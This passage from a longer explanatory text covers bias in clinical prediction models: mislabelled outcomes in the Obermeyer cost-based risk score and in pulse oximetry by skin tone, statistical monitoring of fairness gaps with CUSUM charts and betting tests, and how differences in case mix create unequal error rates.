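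The score worked equally well for both groups when judged by costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A hospital that monitored calibration against cost would have found almost no gap, no matter how often it checked.

The score underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

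The two results fit together because the hospital system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their needs. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other obstacles, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of the health system.

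Comparing flag rates would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the score seemed biased in their favour. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients from both groups at the threshold were equally ill, the Black share of those above it rose to 46.5%.

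To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
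| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well on all the outcomes, so a developer could have defended choosing any of them, but the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first row and the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

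Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the programme had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

Whether the same predictions pass a fairness check depends on the outcome chosen. The billing records may have been accurate, but treating them as a measure of need was a mistake. Cost would be a sensible label for a programme meant only to save money. A hospital therefore has to decide what a score is for before it can judge whether the score is fair.

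The count of chronic conditions may understate how ill Black patients in the study were. Patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9).

### A sensor that reads too high

Faulty inputs can cause label bias too. Many deterioration alerts rely on a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much gets through. Melanin also absorbs some of the light, so skin colour can affect the reading. The accurate method is to analyse a sample of arterial blood.

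In the 2020 study mentioned earlier, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the two methods in patients receiving extra oxygen. When the clip showed 92 to 96%, a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed less than 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reported that pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of readings from White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that this also happened more often with Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals.

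These studies used race as a rough guide to skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 at home. On average, readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. But the home guidance told people to seek help at 94% or below, so a small shift near that threshold could affect whether a patient sought help. When the true oxygen level was 92% or less, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common for darker skin.

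How much harm this does is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse than other patients, but that the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about whether the consequences differ by race.

Regulators have moved slowly. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a non-binding draft on how manufacturers should test and label these devices. According to Healthcare Dive, the draft recommends testing across the range of skin pigmentation and putting a prominent statement on devices that perform comparably across that range. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is only a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

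Hospitals can't rely on the usual accuracy figure, ARMS, which describes the typical size of a sensor's error. Martin and colleagues found that it did not adequately reflect differences in missed low oxygen between skin tones. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips won FDA clearance in 2026 for a sensor with an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. The new sensor may well be better, but that figure doesn't measure how often it misses low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

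In a deterioration alert, the sensor's error can affect both the input and the label. A reading that is too high lowers the patient's risk score, so the alert is less likely to flag the patient. The same reading also influences staff decisions. *The Silent Saboteur*, a 2025 teaching case for doctors, describes how a patient with a falsely high reading may go home instead of being admitted. On a ward, such a patient may not be transferred to intensive care, which is the event the hospital counts as a deterioration. The hospital then counts the alert's prediction of no event as correct because the record doesn't contain one.

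Removing race from the inputs doesn't remove the error. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models that used heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation predicted patients' ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.72 when the oxygen values came from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 when they came from arterial blood (0.5 is chance). The error can also spread to other variables. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate missing blood-gas results from pulse oximeter readings. If a hospital stores these estimates beside real results, its laboratory data may also contain the oximeter's errors.

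Some diagnoses depend partly on a sensor reading. Sleep studies often count a disturbance in breathing only if the patient's oxygen falls by at least 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports work by Azarbarzin and colleagues on two large cohorts, in which the share of airflow disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was about 20% lower in Black participants than in White participants. Software trained to match a severity score based on this criterion would learn to underestimate Black patients' illness, but would look accurate when a hospital checked it against that score.

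### Diagnoses and image labels

Diagnostic rules can cause label bias even when the sensor is perfect. For sleep apnoea, fewer women are diagnosed under the 4% rule than under the looser 3% rule. If a hospital switched rules, its model's measured performance for women would change even though the model stayed the same.

Other labels depend on a clinician's judgement. Suppose doctors attribute chest pain to anxiety more readily in women than in men. Some women with heart disease will then be recorded as having anxiety instead. A model trained on those records will learn to underestimate women's risk of heart disease, and its low scores will match the recorded diagnoses.

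AI models that read medical images have this problem when their labels come from radiology reports, because those labels reflect what a radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the scan shows. Radiologists can miss a faint abnormality or leave out one that is irrelevant to the referring doctor's question.

Portable bedside machines tend to produce poorer images, so radiologists may miss more disease in a group that is scanned on them more often. Image-reading software that misses the same disease will seem accurate when checked against their reports. A radiologist who sees the software's output before writing the report may also repeat its mistake, which then becomes the label.

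When labels come from radiologists' reports, a patient whose disease was missed by both the software and the radiologist counts as healthy, so published differences between patient groups in the rate of missed disease can be too small.

### How mislabelling creates or hides a gap

Suppose first that the example alert works equally well for both groups, so that it catches 128 of group B's 160 deteriorations, or 80%. The hospital counts transfers to intensive care as deteriorations. But the ward that treats most of group B uses the same code for planned transfers after surgery, and 40 patients in group B had one. The alert flagged four of them, in line with its usual false alarm rate. Group B's measured sensitivity is

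(128 + 4)/(160 + 40) = 66%

Group A's wards code planned transfers separately, so its figure is still 80%, and the hospital reports a 14-point gap that does not exist. If the hospital lowered the threshold for group B in response, nurses would answer more false alarms because of a coding problem.

Now take the alert as it really is, with a sensitivity of 65% in group B. Suppose that 30 of the 56 patients it misses have low oxygen that the finger clip does not show, and that the record lists them as stable. Measured sensitivity becomes

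104/(104 + 26) = 80%

This equals group A's figure, and the false alarm rate is still about 10% in both groups. The alert now appears to satisfy equalised odds, although it misses the same 56 patients as before.

Label errors don't always distort sensitivity. If the record lost a quarter of group B's deteriorations at random, flagged or not, the hospital would still measure sensitivity correctly, at 78/(78 + 42), or 65%. But positive predictive value would fall from 36% to 27%, which could make flags look less reliable in group B than in group A. To hide a gap in sensitivity, the errors have to fall mainly on patients the alert missed. A faulty measurement that affects both the score and the label can easily cause this pattern.

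### Checking the labels

One check is to repeat the comparison with a second outcome less open to the same bias. Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored sleep apnoea by the heart-rate response to each disturbance, and found no comparable difference between Black and White participants. In Black participants, the heart-rate measure was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with them. This suggests that the heart-rate measure was the better label for this group.

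For a deterioration alert, death is an obvious second outcome because hospitals rarely fail to record it. But a hospital may have too few deaths in a small group to learn much from them. The second outcome also needs a different source from the first, because two outcomes that both depend on the finger clip could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

A hospital can also have clinicians re-label a random sample of patients from each group. Two reviewers separately apply written criteria without seeing the original label or the alert's output, and a third settles disagreements. Reviewers who know that the alert fired may look harder for a deterioration. Ideally they would not know the patient's group either, but it is hard to hide in a full chart. If the AI reads images, reviewers should re-examine the scan rather than the report.

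False events are easy to find by reviewing charts. In the first example, group B has 200 recorded deteriorations, and a random 50 of their charts would include about ten planned transfers. Reviewing those 50 charts at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. Events that the record wrongly leaves out are harder to find. In the second example, reviewers might find none of them, because the charts contain the same false oxygen readings. Reviewers can also share the assumptions that led their colleagues to the wrong diagnosis.

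When better labels are unavailable, a hospital can calculate how much label error would overturn its conclusion. In the second example it has measured a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. Suppose it would act if group B's true figure were 70% or lower. The number of unrecorded deteriorations among unflagged patients that would bring it down to 70% is

104/0.70 − 130 = 19

Group B has 1,686 unflagged patients with no recorded deterioration, so errors in about one in 89 of those labels would be enough.

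Outside evidence can help judge whether that is plausible. Suppose group B consists of Black patients, and 200 of the 1,686 had a clip reading between 92% and 96%. At the rate in the Michigan study, about 23 would have hidden low oxygen. This estimate is probably too high, because the Michigan patients were already receiving oxygen, and some patients with low oxygen would not meet the hospital's definition of deterioration. Still, 23 is close enough to 19 that the hospital should not assume the sensitivities are really equal.

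The same calculation can support a finding. If the hospital had measured 65% in group B, the gap would disappear if 30 of the 56 misses recorded there were false, or if the record omitted 208 misses in group A, more than the 180 it contains. Errors that large seem unlikely, so the hospital could reasonably act on the gap while still checking the labels.

### What calculation cannot detect

Two hospitals could have identical records for group B, showing 130 deteriorations, of which the alert flagged 104. Suppose the records are correct at the first hospital, but at the second another 30 patients deteriorated and were recorded as stable. Any statistic computed from the records would be the same at both hospitals, so adding more patients or using a more sophisticated fairness metric would not reveal which hospital's records are wrong.

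Pfohl and colleagues point out that biased measurement can produce systematic errors that nobody can detect in the observed data without knowing how the bias arises. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that many causal accounts can fit the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

Other entries in a patient's record may help to identify wrong oximeter readings, but they can be unreliable for this. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that used routine bedside data to predict when a finger-clip oximeter would read at least 3% too high. Its performance was disappointing in a second dataset. Hospitals also often lack details that might help. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation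 Measurements* drew on several hospital databases that recorded neither the brand of oximeter nor the quality of its signal. A hospital could start storing both with every reading, but it would still have to compare readings with blood samples from patients with a range of skin tones to learn how far off its sensors are.

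## Tracking gaps over time and setting alarms

To notice fairness drift, a hospital has to measure each gap repeatedly and decide how big a change should prompt an investigation. Staff waste time on chance fluctuations if the limit is too tight, but if it is too loose, a group of patients gets worse predictions for months before anyone investigates.

### Ten years of surgical predictions

The surgical study by Davis and colleagues provides good evidence that gaps change over time. They built three models that predict whether a patient will die, develop pneumonia or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of an operation. The models follow the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over ten years. They trained the models on operations from 2013 in US veterans' hospitals, then applied them to operations up to September 2023 and calculated the gaps between Black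 and White patients and between women and men for each quarter. The data cover 1,739,666 operations.

At the start, the pneumonia model's specificity was about one percentage point higher for Black patients than for White patients. It then fell in both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap widened.

The same model's calibration and accuracy gaps between women and men moved in opposite directions. The calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse for men and held steady for women. The gap in accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, widened. A committee that tracked only the calibration gap would have reported progress even though predictions for men had got worse.

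Davis and colleagues also tested whether routine maintenance limits gaps. They ran a second version of each model and had software recalibrate it whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated. The software recalibrated the model of deaths twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, specificity by race | Widened | Still widened |
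| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the original in later years |
| Pneumonia, specificity by sex | Widened | Still widened |
| Death, specificity by sex | Widened | Widened more slowly |
| Readmission, specificity by sex | Widened | Close to its starting size |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |

Updating did more for overall performance than for the gaps. Men had 91% of the operations, so recalibrating on everybody's results mostly fits the model to men. That is probably why the updates improved men's pneumonia predictions more than women's, and brought back a calibration gap that had been closing. (The paper is inconsistent about the pneumonia model's accuracy gap by sex. Its statistical test found no effect of updating, but its discussion credits updating with easing the gap somewhat.)

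The study is exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they partly compensated by using a 1% significance level instead of the usual 5%. They also had ten years of complete data to look back on, while a hospital has to judge each new figure as it arrives, usually with far fewer patients. Even this national dataset had too few patients of other races to track them quarterly.

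### Building a monitor

A monitor needs a window, a baseline, a gap to track and a rule for raising an alarm.

The window is the period that each measurement covers. With a three-month window, the example hospital has about 225 deteriorations in group A and 40 in group B, and chance typically moves the gap in sensitivity by 8 points. Some monitors use a fixed number of patients instead of a fixed period, which keeps chance variation more even. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that hospitals treat very different numbers of patients in the same period, so one limit will not suit them all.

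The baseline, μ_0, is the average gap while the system is working as expected. It is better to average over a long period. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used four years of hospital births to set the expected rate of newborns in poor condition. They then monitored the fifth year, with separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers. The example hospital can use only its first year, when the gap was 15 points.

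The choice of gap depends mainly on how staff use the output, but some gaps change even when nothing is wrong with the alert. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a condition becomes more common in one group, while the characteristics of patients with and without it stay the same. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay fixed, but the share of patients flagged changes. Suppose that in a bad winter 12% of group B deteriorate instead of 8%. The alert's sensitivity is still 65%, but it now flags 16.6% of the group instead of 14.4%, and its positive predictive value rises from 36% to 47%. A monitor on either of those figures could raise an alarm just because more patients are deteriorating. A real winter may also change the characteristics of deteriorating patients, which would change sensitivity too.

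For the alarm rule, many monitors use a CUSUM, the running total of departures from the expected value:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (S_t − μ_0) − κ)

alarm when C_t ≥ h

S_t is the gap in the latest window, and C_t is the running total, which starts at zero. In each window, the hospital subtracts the baseline and a small allowance κ from the gap and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. The allowance keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up, and a common choice is half of the smallest shift worth catching. To catch a shift of 8 points, the example hospital would set κ to 4 and add the gap minus 19 each quarter.

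The table shows this rule applied to the drift described earlier, in which group A's sensitivity rises to 82% in the second year and group B's falls to 54%. The alarm limit h is 24 points. The baseline comes from the first year, so that year's rows only show how the total moves when nothing has changed.

| Quarter | Group B deteriorations flagged, out of 40 | Gap (points) | Gap minus 19 | Running total |
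|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first | 27 | 12.5 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Year 1, second | 24 | 20 | +1 | 1 |
| Year 1, third | 28 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| Year 1, fourth | 25 | 17.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Year 2, first | 23 | 24.5 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| Year 2, second | 22 | 27 | +8 | 13.5 |
| Year 2, third | 20 | 32 | +13 | 26.5 (alarm) |
| Year 2, fourth | 21 | 29.5 | +10.5 | 37 |

The alarm comes at the end of the third quarter. A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever the gap in a single quarter exceeded a set limit. To give false alarms as rarely as this CUSUM, that limit would have to be about 34 points, which the gap never reaches. A running total is better at catching modest but persistent changes. In an example from escalator maintenance, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that a CUSUM had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, even under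 a very strict limit. A chart that tested each observation separately never raised an alarm, even under a loose one.

This CUSUM misses two kinds of problem. First, it treats the original 15-point gap as normal, so the total will stay near zero even if that gap lasts a decade. Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since launch and testing whether it is below a fixed minimum. The example hospital needs both tests. If the hospital required a sensitivity of at least 70% in every group, group B would fail from the start.

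The rule also tracks only the difference between the groups, so the total would not rise if the alert got worse for both groups at the same rate, or only for group A. Running the rule on each group's sensitivity as well fixes this.

### False alarms and delays

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. The time between false alarms (the in-control average run length) is how long the monitor runs on average before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h increases both.

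The next table gives approximate values for the example hospital, using a standard formula that assumes the quarterly gap follows a bell curve around its true value. The delays are for the drift in the second year, when the alert misses about 4.5 more deteriorations per quarter in group B than before.

| Alarm limit h | Time between false alarms | Detection delay | Extra deteriorations missed in group B before the alarm |
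|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 3 years | 1.5 quarters | 7 |
| 16 points | 10 years | 2.4 quarters | 11 |
| 24 points | 30 years | 3.2 quarters | 15 |
| 32 points | 85 years | 4.1 quarters | 18 |

A false alarm leads to an investigation, which may take a few days of an analyst's and a clinician's time. Missing several deteriorations would be worse, so the lower limits seem preferable. For a single gap, a limit of 8 or 16 points would be reasonable.

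These figures assume that the hospital knows the true baseline, but after one year its estimate could easily be off by 4 points. If the true gap at launch was 19 points rather than 15, the error would equal the whole allowance, and with h at 24, false alarms would come about every four years instead of every 30. If the true gap was 11 points, the monitor would take about five quarters to detect the same 13-point widening, instead of three. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes a way to estimate this risk in advance. The analyst simulates many baseline periods, sets the alarm limit from each one as if it were the true baseline, and counts how often the resulting monitors raise false alarms.

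### Checking many groups at once

A hospital will usually track more than one gap. Suppose it compares ten pairs of groups on three measures every month and investigates any change that is significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect 1.5 false alarms a month, or 18 a year. Testing even a single gap every month gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who keep finding nothing will probably stop investigating properly.

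With a CUSUM, the false alarms from each gap add up in the same way. Thirty running totals that each give one false alarm every 30 years will together give about one a year. If the hospital used the 16-point limit for all of them, it would get about three false alarms a year.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each has to reach 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round of tests below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. The minimum detectable gap for a year of data on group B rises from 11 points to 16, and the chance of detecting the 15-point gap falls from 96% to about 73%.

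A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the analyst ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The limit is 0.05/30 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/30 for the second smallest, and so on. The analyst finds the last test in the ranking with a p-value below its limit, then raises an alarm for that test and every test ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest were large, Bonferroni's correction would raise one alarm and this method would raise three.

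Both methods require knowing the total number of tests, but monitoring adds new tests for as long as the system is in use. Dolin and colleagues point to "online" versions, which can be applied to each test as it arrives while controlling the false discovery rate over the whole sequence.

Surveillance of medical implants faces the same problem. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* applied CUSUMs to British registry data on hundreds of hip components and combinations of them, and adapted false discovery control to the task. The paper describes one step of its algorithm as a heuristic that still needs testing by simulation, so hospitals can't copy a settled procedure from implant surveillance.

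### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the analyst decides in advance when to look at the data. Someone who looks every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually find one, even if the gap is zero. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that stays valid even if the analyst looks after every patient.

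The test works like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the alert treats the two groups differently. Each round pairs a patient from group A who deteriorated with one from group B who did. Write 1 if the alert flagged the patient and 0 if it did not. The sceptic's money then changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (flag in A − flag in B))

The sceptic chooses the stake λ before seeing the pair. If λ is 0.3, the money grows by 30% when the alert flagged only the patient from group A and shrinks by 30% when it flagged only the patient from group B. Otherwise the money stays the same.

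If the alert is equally sensitive in both groups, gains and losses are equally likely, so no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the sceptic's money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit applies to the whole monitoring period, so the hospital can check the total as often as it likes and declare a gap as soon as the total reaches $20.

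In the example hospital, the alert flags only the group A patient in 28% of pairs (0.80 × 0.35) and only the group B patient in 13% (0.20 × 0.65). With λ at 0.3, the sceptic would typically need about 110 pairs to reach $20, which would take around eight months because group B has 13 deteriorations a month. Chugg and colleagues' method starts the stake at zero and adjusts it based on earlier results, so reaching $20 can take longer. When several group A patients arrive between two from group B, the method uses their average.

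Halving the gap makes the test take at least four times as long, according to the bound that Chugg and colleagues prove. Tracking more groups lengthens the test less. With ten comparisons, the hospital would wait for one of the bets to reach $200 instead of $20, which takes about 1.8 times as long.

To detect drift from an existing gap, the hospital can subtract a tolerance, so that the sceptic's bet pays only when the gap exceeds, for example, 15 points. With that tolerance, the betting test would take about 11 months to detect the second-year drift, compared with nearly ten for the CUSUM with a limit of 24. The chance that the betting test ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, provided the true gap at launch was no more than 15 points, whereas the CUSUM has about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. The betting test therefore suits situations where a false accusation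 would have serious consequences, such as a dispute with a vendor. For routine safety monitoring, a hospital may prefer the CUSUM because it detects drift sooner.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated standard tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeating a standard test without correction was occasionally faster, but only at settings where the false alarm rate was above 50%. A correction that halves the significance level with each repeat controlled false alarms but made the test slower than betting. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one partway through, the betting test kept its guarantee and still detected the change. It may miss a gap that closes soon after it opens.

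*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a related test for an auditor who can only send cases to a model and see its outputs. The test also allows for a tolerated gap and is designed to reach a decision with as few cases as possible. It can use risk scores as well as flags, but testing the scores only approximates testing whether the flags are fair.

### The case for formal tests

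Dolin and colleagues argue that methods with explicit error rates should be standard for clinical AI. They cite a 2024 review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They call a method "statistically valid" if it comes with stated assumptions and a stated probability of raising a false alarm or missing a real change. Without these figures, a hospital whose monitor has raised no alarms for a year can't judge how likely it is that the monitor missed a real change.

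Hospitals can consider three alternatives to formal tests. A model that keeps learning from new data adapts quickly, but it can fit noise, and the constant changes make it hard to tell which version caused an error. Bayesian methods estimate the probability that a change has occurred, but they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods track how uncertain the model's predictions become and need few assumptions about the data, but they tend to react only after performance has dropped.

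Dolin and colleagues propose testing the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patients, as well as the average. If the alert improved for one kind of patient and got worse for another, the pattern would change even if the average did not. Such a test needs more patients as the number of traits grows, and they list detecting gradual decline within a subgroup as an open problem. Their tests also assume that patients within each period are independent, which an outbreak on a ward would violate. The statistical guarantees of such tests do not cover errors in the labels, such as undiagnosed cases.

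### How monitors have performed in trials

Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on simulated patients, so they knew exactly when the gap changed. The monitor compared patients with public or no insurance to patients with commercial insurance, and tracked either the gap in sensitivity or the gap in false alarm rates, whichever was larger. Each window held 1,200 patients, and the first eight windows set the baseline. From window 20 of 40, the researchers suppressed the risk scores of the disadvantaged group. They did this for 16 diseases in each of three simulated cohorts, for a total of 48 runs. They set the alarm limit at different multiples of the baseline's standard deviation.

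| Alarm limit | Changes detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

No single cohort showed the usual trade-off between false alarms and delay that appears in the table. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The cohort with the seven missed changes had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest alarm limit, even though its changes were already the hardest to see. In the cohort with the false alarms, the baseline gap was lower and more variable. A hospital that tuned its limit on one of these cohorts and used it on the other would get a very different error rate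 from the one it planned for.

The small allowance may have been part of the problem. The gap's standard deviation was around 0.05, so a baseline averaged over eight windows would typically be off by about 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005. An error of that size would push the running total up, or hold it down, in every window. A larger allowance or a longer baseline might have made the cohorts behave more alike. Three simulated cohorts are also too few to show how often limits fail to transfer. Roy and colleagues recommend no default limit. They advise hospitals to decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, set the limit using data from their own patients, and set it again when the population changes.

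*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a change in patient mix using real mammograms. The researchers trained a model on a dataset from Emory University in Atlanta to identify suspicious mammograms. Its sensitivity was 68% overall, 57% for women aged 80 or over and 60% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, though the last figure is based on only 67 suspicious images. The researchers then drew 200 batches of 1,000 images and, after the hundredth, raised the share of images from one of these two groups by 30 percentage points. They used a CUSUM to track the model's sensitivity in each batch.

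The monitor detected the change within one batch for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, with one false alarm, and within two batches for the oldest women, with four false alarms. This is quick, but few clinics will ever see a change this extreme. The share of images from women aged 80 or over jumped from about 5% to 35% overnight.

The monitor also tracked sensitivity across the whole batch, not within the group. It detected a change in who was being screened, while the model's performance for each group stayed the same. It could easily miss the opposite case, in which the patients stay the same and the model fails one group. Women aged 80 or over account for 6.5% of the suspicious images in the dataset. If the model began to miss all of these images, overall sensitivity would fall by less than 4 points. Kundu and colleagues had set the allowance at 6 points, so the running total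 would tend to stay near zero. Tracking sensitivity within the group would solve this, but a batch of 1,000 images contains only about two suspicious images from women of that age, so each window would have to be many times larger.

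## Working out what a gap between groups means

Suppose the example hospital has checked its labels and has enough patients to be confident of the gap, so the alert does catch 80% of deteriorations in group A and only 65% in group B. The hospital still doesn't know why. The alert may be worse at recognising deterioration in group B. Or it may respond the same way to equally sick patients in both groups, while more of group B's deteriorations happen in patients who looked fairly safe.

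### Possible causes

The model may fit one group poorly, often because few of its training patients came from that group. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, a 2022 audit of models used to plan care near the end of life, describes a likely case. Among cancer inpatients, a score from Epic had lower sensitivity for Hispanic patients than for others, and its predicted risks matched outcomes less well, especially for Hispanic men. The outcome was not significantly more or less common in Hispanic patients, so a difference in case mix is a less likely explanation.

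The same signs can also indicate different levels of risk in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes, which is more common in Asian Americans than in White Americans of the same age and body mass index. A model that uses only age and body mass index therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for White patients. If doctors screen everyone whose predicted risk is at least 1.5%, they in effect apply a threshold of 3% actual risk to Asian patients and 1% to White patients.

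Case mix is how patients in a group are spread across levels of risk and kinds of illness. Differences in case mix can produce a gap between groups even if every predicted risk is correct. Selection bias is a difference between the patients in the data and those the system is meant to serve. It can arise when ill people in one group stay away from hospital more often than those in another.

### How a perfectly calibrated model produces a gap

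In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model whose predicted risks are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 patients each, and it flags every patient with a risk of 20% or more.

| Predicted risk | Group 1: patients | Group 1: deteriorate | Group 2: patients | Group 2: deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 700 | 14 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 30 |
| 40% (flagged) | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
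| Total | 1,000 | 58 | 1,000 | 84 |

In each group, the hospital flags 100 patients and catches 40 deteriorations. Sensitivity is 69% (40/58) in group 1 and 48% (40/84) in group 2. The difference comes mainly from the 200 patients in group 2 with a 15% risk, who get no flag although 30 of them deteriorate. A patient with a 15% risk in group 1 would not get a flag either, but group 1 has no such patients.

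The false alarm rate is almost the same in the two groups, at 6.4% and 6.6%. The example hospital's alert has a similar pattern, with equal specificity and unequal sensitivity, so case mix could in principle explain its gap too.

For any calibrated model,

sensitivity = (predicted risks of flagged patients, added up)/(predicted risks of all patients, added up)

Sensitivity therefore depends only on how a group's patients are spread across the risk scale and where the threshold falls. Moving the threshold can reverse the gap. With a threshold of 15%, the hospital would catch 70 of group 2's 84 deteriorations, or 83%, while group 1's sensitivity would stay at 69%.

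*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, describes a model that ranks patients equally well in two age groups, with an AUROC of 0.81 both for patients under 65 and for older ones. But 56% of the older patients were admitted, compared with 31% of the younger ones. With risks distributed so differently, a single threshold will usually catch different shares of the two groups' admissions.

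### The argument over unequal error rates

In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that gaps in error rates are a poor guide to unfairness. A flag is worth raising when its expected benefit to the patient outweighs its drawbacks, and whether it does depends on the patient's risk. If the benefits and drawbacks are the same for everyone, the best rule is to use one risk threshold for all patients. But groups nearly always differ in how risk is distributed, so the best rule will nearly always give them different error rates.

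Whether a hospital applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats patients close to the threshold. Error rates average over all patients, including those far from the threshold, so a gap in error rates between groups doesn't by itself show that the standard differs. This problem is called infra-marginality.

Making the rates equal then means using a worse rule for at least one group. Lowering group 1's sensitivity would only add missed cases. To raise group 2's to 69%, the hospital would have to flag 120 patients with a 15% risk. That would catch another 18 deteriorations but also cause 102 false alarms, or 5.7 for each deterioration caught. A threshold of 20% implies that the hospital accepts no more than four.

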